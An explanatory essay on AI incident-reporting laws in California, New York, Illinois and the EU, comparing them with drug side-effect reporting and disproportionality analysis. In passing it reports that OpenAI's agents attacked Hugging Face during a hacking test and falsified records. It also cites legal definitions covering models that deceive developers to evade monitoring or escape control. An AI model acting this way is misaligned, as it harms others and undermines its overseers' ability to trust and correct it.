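| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
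| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | 72 hours | Developers' summaries of their yearly audits, from 2028 |
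| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No publication required |

In California and New York, a developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Tech Jacks Solutions described the same limit in the Illinois bill shortly before the governor signed it.

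AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crime or escape from human control
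- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, including any that directly or indirectly lead to a single death, serious harm to one person's health, or serious harm to property. The code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply, explicitly includes mental health. It allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. Developers that haven't signed the code must still report "without undue delay".

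Suppose a chatbot's bad advice seriously injures one person a day. After a year it has injured 365 people, but each incident is far below California's threshold of 50. The other three definitions probably wouldn't apply either, since a chatbot that gives bad advice hasn't obviously escaped anyone's control. In the EU, each injury could count if the developer heard about it and suspected its model of contributing.

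### The first year in California

Official counts under the American laws are not yet available. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027 under *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

One decision has become public, however. In August 2026 an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Investigators found that the agents had falsified records, but the law counts deception only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents were taking a hacking test, and it is debatable whether that test was designed to provoke deception of OpenAI. The law gives no way to measure the increase in risk. It is unclear which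 condition the office thought was missing.

The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let outside investigators in. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If no incident qualifies for reporting, a lack of reports doesn't show whether a company is complying with the law or ignoring it.

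Two weeks later OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents these as next steps, so they aren't yet binding.

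### A duty to report what a company knows

The deadlines in these laws start when a developer learns of an incident. The laws can therefore make companies tell the government what they already know, but they create little new knowledge. For example, in March 2025 delighted users emailed Sam Altman about what ChatGPT had revealed to them, and a reporting law would not have helped anyone at OpenAI recognise those emails as a warning.

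Moving knowledge from developers to an authority is still useful. If every developer had to report, the authority's list of incidents would be less skewed towards the companies that disclose the most than METR's list is. The authority could also notice when several companies had the same problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and argues that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

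A duty to report may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose, using invented figures, that extra monitoring costs a developer $8 million and saves it $10 million by catching faults early, so the developer pays for it. If the monitoring also has a 30% chance of uncovering a reportable incident, and reporting one would cost $10 million in investigations and lost business, the expected cost rises to $11 million and exceeds the savings. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has cut its monitoring for this reason, but such evidence would be hard to find. Developers also have reasons to want to discover a fault before a journalist does.

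One remedy is to keep reports confidential, so that filing them does companies less harm. California and New York exempt the reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), even the versions sent to California's legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. Confidentiality may encourage honest reporting, but it also prevents outsiders from learning from the reports or checking them.

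New York makes it harder for a company to ignore evidence it already has. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by postponing its official conclusion. The New York State Senate's text of the amended act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of revenue, and the embarrassment of being caught would probably matter more.

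None of this obliges a company to collect the facts. SB 53 helps a little by making large developers publish how they identify critical incidents and then follow their own procedures. Illinois will also require an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* states that auditors will examine the models' risks and the measures against them. The difference could matter because an auditor who only checks compliance can find that a promised monitoring system was switched off, but would pass a company that promised very little monitoring.

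The EU code deals with the problem more directly. Companies that sign it commit to looking for serious incidents in sources such as news reports, social media and incident databases, and to making it easy for users to report them. American drug law has a comparable rule. Manufacturers must promptly review information about side effects from any source and report serious, unexpected ones within 15 days.

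Members of the public can also report incidents to California through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This gives the state a source that doesn't depend on the developer. But SB 53 requires Cal OES to review only the developers' reports, and reviewing the public's is optional. Few people outside a company are likely to see a model deceive its developer.

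### How many side effects go unreported

Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists and patients send in when they suspect that a drug caused a problem. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of such reports with the number of reactions found by other means, such as checking patients' records. Across the studies, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

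That range makes it hard to correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports. One hundred reports would represent about 560 actual reactions if 82% go unreported, but 5,000 if 98% do.

Serious reactions are not reliably reported more often than others. Among general practitioners, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious reactions. Doctors may not report a reaction because they assume a known side effect isn't worth reporting, or because they are unsure that the drug caused it.

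Later American research on vaccines found higher reporting rates but just as much variation. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) estimated that VAERS, the national reporting system, had captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, the range was 12% to 64%. The reporting rate for anaphylaxis varied nearly sixfold between vaccines even though the reaction is dramatic and usually starts within minutes of the injection, which should make it one of the easiest to connect with a vaccine.

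An AI developer could measure its own reporting rate similarly, by having experts look for a particular fault in a random sample of conversations and then checking how many affected users had complained.

Reporting rates can also change suddenly. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone that many New Zealanders took every day, began supplying tablets that looked different but contained the same active ingredient. According to Faasse, Cundy and Petrie's *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (2009), the authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years and received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, about a 2,000-fold increase in the yearly rate. Tests found no fault in the new tablets that could explain the increase. Newspapers and television had covered the story heavily, and later research by some of the same researchers found that reports rose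 after television items, especially reports of the symptoms mentioned on air.

Some of those patients may have reacted badly to the new tablets, and publicity can prompt people to report real side effects they had blamed on something else. But a 2,000-fold rise without a matching fault in the tablets shows that the number of reports can depend very little on the number of harms. The complaints in 2024 that Claude had been "dumbed down" may have been a smaller example of reports rising without a matching fault.

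### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it during pregnancy. Some of their babies were born with very short or missing limbs. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told the manufacturer that he suspected the drug was the cause, and the company withdrew it in Germany less than two weeks later. The following month, the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported in a letter to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies he had seen whose mothers took thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities. He put the normal rate of abnormalities at about 1.5%.

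Most doctors had never seen a case of such a rare injury, so a few cases in one practice were enough to make somebody look for a cause. Doctors' observations identified the cause without a trial, but only after the drug had been on sale for four years and had injured roughly 10,000 children.

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many people who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common, and a heart attack caused by Vioxx looked like any other. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart. A later trial of about 2,600 people found 1.50 confirmed heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year with Vioxx and 0.78 with a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

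A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would therefore have expected about one and a half such events a year instead of slightly less than one, a difference too small to notice in a single practice. Yet Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, far more than the number of children thalidomide injured.

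More reports would not have solved the problem, because a difference in reports can come from a difference in harm or in readiness to report, as with the groups of vaccine recipients. If a news story can triple readiness to report, a doubling of reports might mean twice the harm, no change, or even less harm than before. A hundredfold rise in a very rare injury is much harder to explain by readiness to report alone, although even a huge rise can be misleading when the symptoms are vague, such as tiredness or headaches, as happened with the New Zealand tablets. In general, spontaneous reports are good at detecting distinctive harms but bad at detecting an increase in harms that are already common.

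As with drugs, a few reports are informative when an AI fault is distinctive, such as Thai characters in an English answer or an agent that wipes a home folder. But divorces and false beliefs are common without chatbots, so a chatbot could cause many more of them without any one case looking unusual.

Suicide is a harder case. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If chatbots raised that number by a hypothetical 1%, almost 500 more people would die, but the total has sometimes changed by more than that from one year to the next. Individual cases can be more distinctive than a heart attack on Vioxx was, because transcripts show what the chatbot said. A transcript can be enough to prove that the chatbot behaved badly, as some of the lawsuits over ChatGPT allege, but estimating how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent overall would require a comparison with similar people who used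 a different chatbot or none.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators seldom know the reporting rate, so they often check whether one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. This is called disproportionality analysis. The table shows this method applied to invented reports about AI models.

| Reports received | Deleted files | Anything else | Total |
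|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | 20 | 3,980 | 4,000 |

Deleted files account for 3% of the reports about the new model and 0.5% of those about the others. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, which is 6 here. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed a widely used rule for drugs, under which a combination of drug and reaction deserves attention if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared value is at least 4, which suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. The example meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 50.

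The method works without a count of users, and a general change in people's willingness to complain doesn't affect the ratio. If users of the new model became twice as likely to report every kind of fault, 60 of 2,000 reports would be about deleted files, and the ratio would still be 6.

Publicity about one fault can distort the ratio, a problem researchers call notoriety bias. If a news story tripled only the reports of deleted files, the ratio would rise to about 17 even though the model deleted no more files than before. Unrelated complaints can cause the opposite error. If 4,000 more people complained that the new model had become less intelligent, deleted files would make up 30 of 5,000 reports, the ratio would fall to 1.2, and the warning would disappear. A wave of complaints about quality, like those about Claude in 2025 and 2026, could hide a safety fault in this way unless staff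 also watched the raw numbers.

The method also doesn't solve the Vioxx problem. If the new model gave bad medical advice one and a half times as often as the others, and users of all the models were equally likely to report it, the ratio would be about 1.5, too low to trigger the rule. A lower threshold would catch the fault but also raise many false alarms. Even a high ratio is only a reason to investigate, because it doesn't measure risk.

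### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drugs are easier to study than chatbots partly because they stay the same. Merck sold the same compound from Vioxx's launch to its withdrawal, so five years of evidence all concerned one product. OpenAI released at least four versions of GPT-5 in about seven months, and system prompts change even more often. By the time enough reports have accumulated about one version, most people may be using another. Chatbots' large audiences partly make up for this, because 100 million conversations a day can produce as many reports in a week as a drug gets in years.

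Doctors also make better reporters than most chatbot users. They can examine the patient, they know what the illness usually looks like, and in some countries they have a legal duty to report. If doctors still fail to report about 94% of reactions, it would be optimistic to expect more from users who may not realise that anything went wrong. But pressing a thumbs-down button is much quicker than filling in a drug reaction form, so the drug figures don't translate directly into an estimate for AI.

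AI developers have much better data than drug companies in other respects. Merck couldn't examine its customers' arteries, but an AI developer can often read the conversation in which a fault occurred and try the same input on another model. For faults that show up in the text, it can also run a graded A/B test within days, whereas the placebo trial of Vioxx took years. Effects on users' lives would take longer to measure. None of the American incident laws requires developers to run such comparisons.

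Outsiders can learn less from AI incident reports than from drug reports. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes individual reports of side effects with patients' names removed, so independent researchers can run their own disproportionality analyses. California will publish only combined figures, without identifying companies. SB 53 requires the state's form to include the date of an incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state may ask for more, but the law doesn't require the form to ask for the model's name. Without that name and a consistent label for the fault, nobody could fill in even the small table above.
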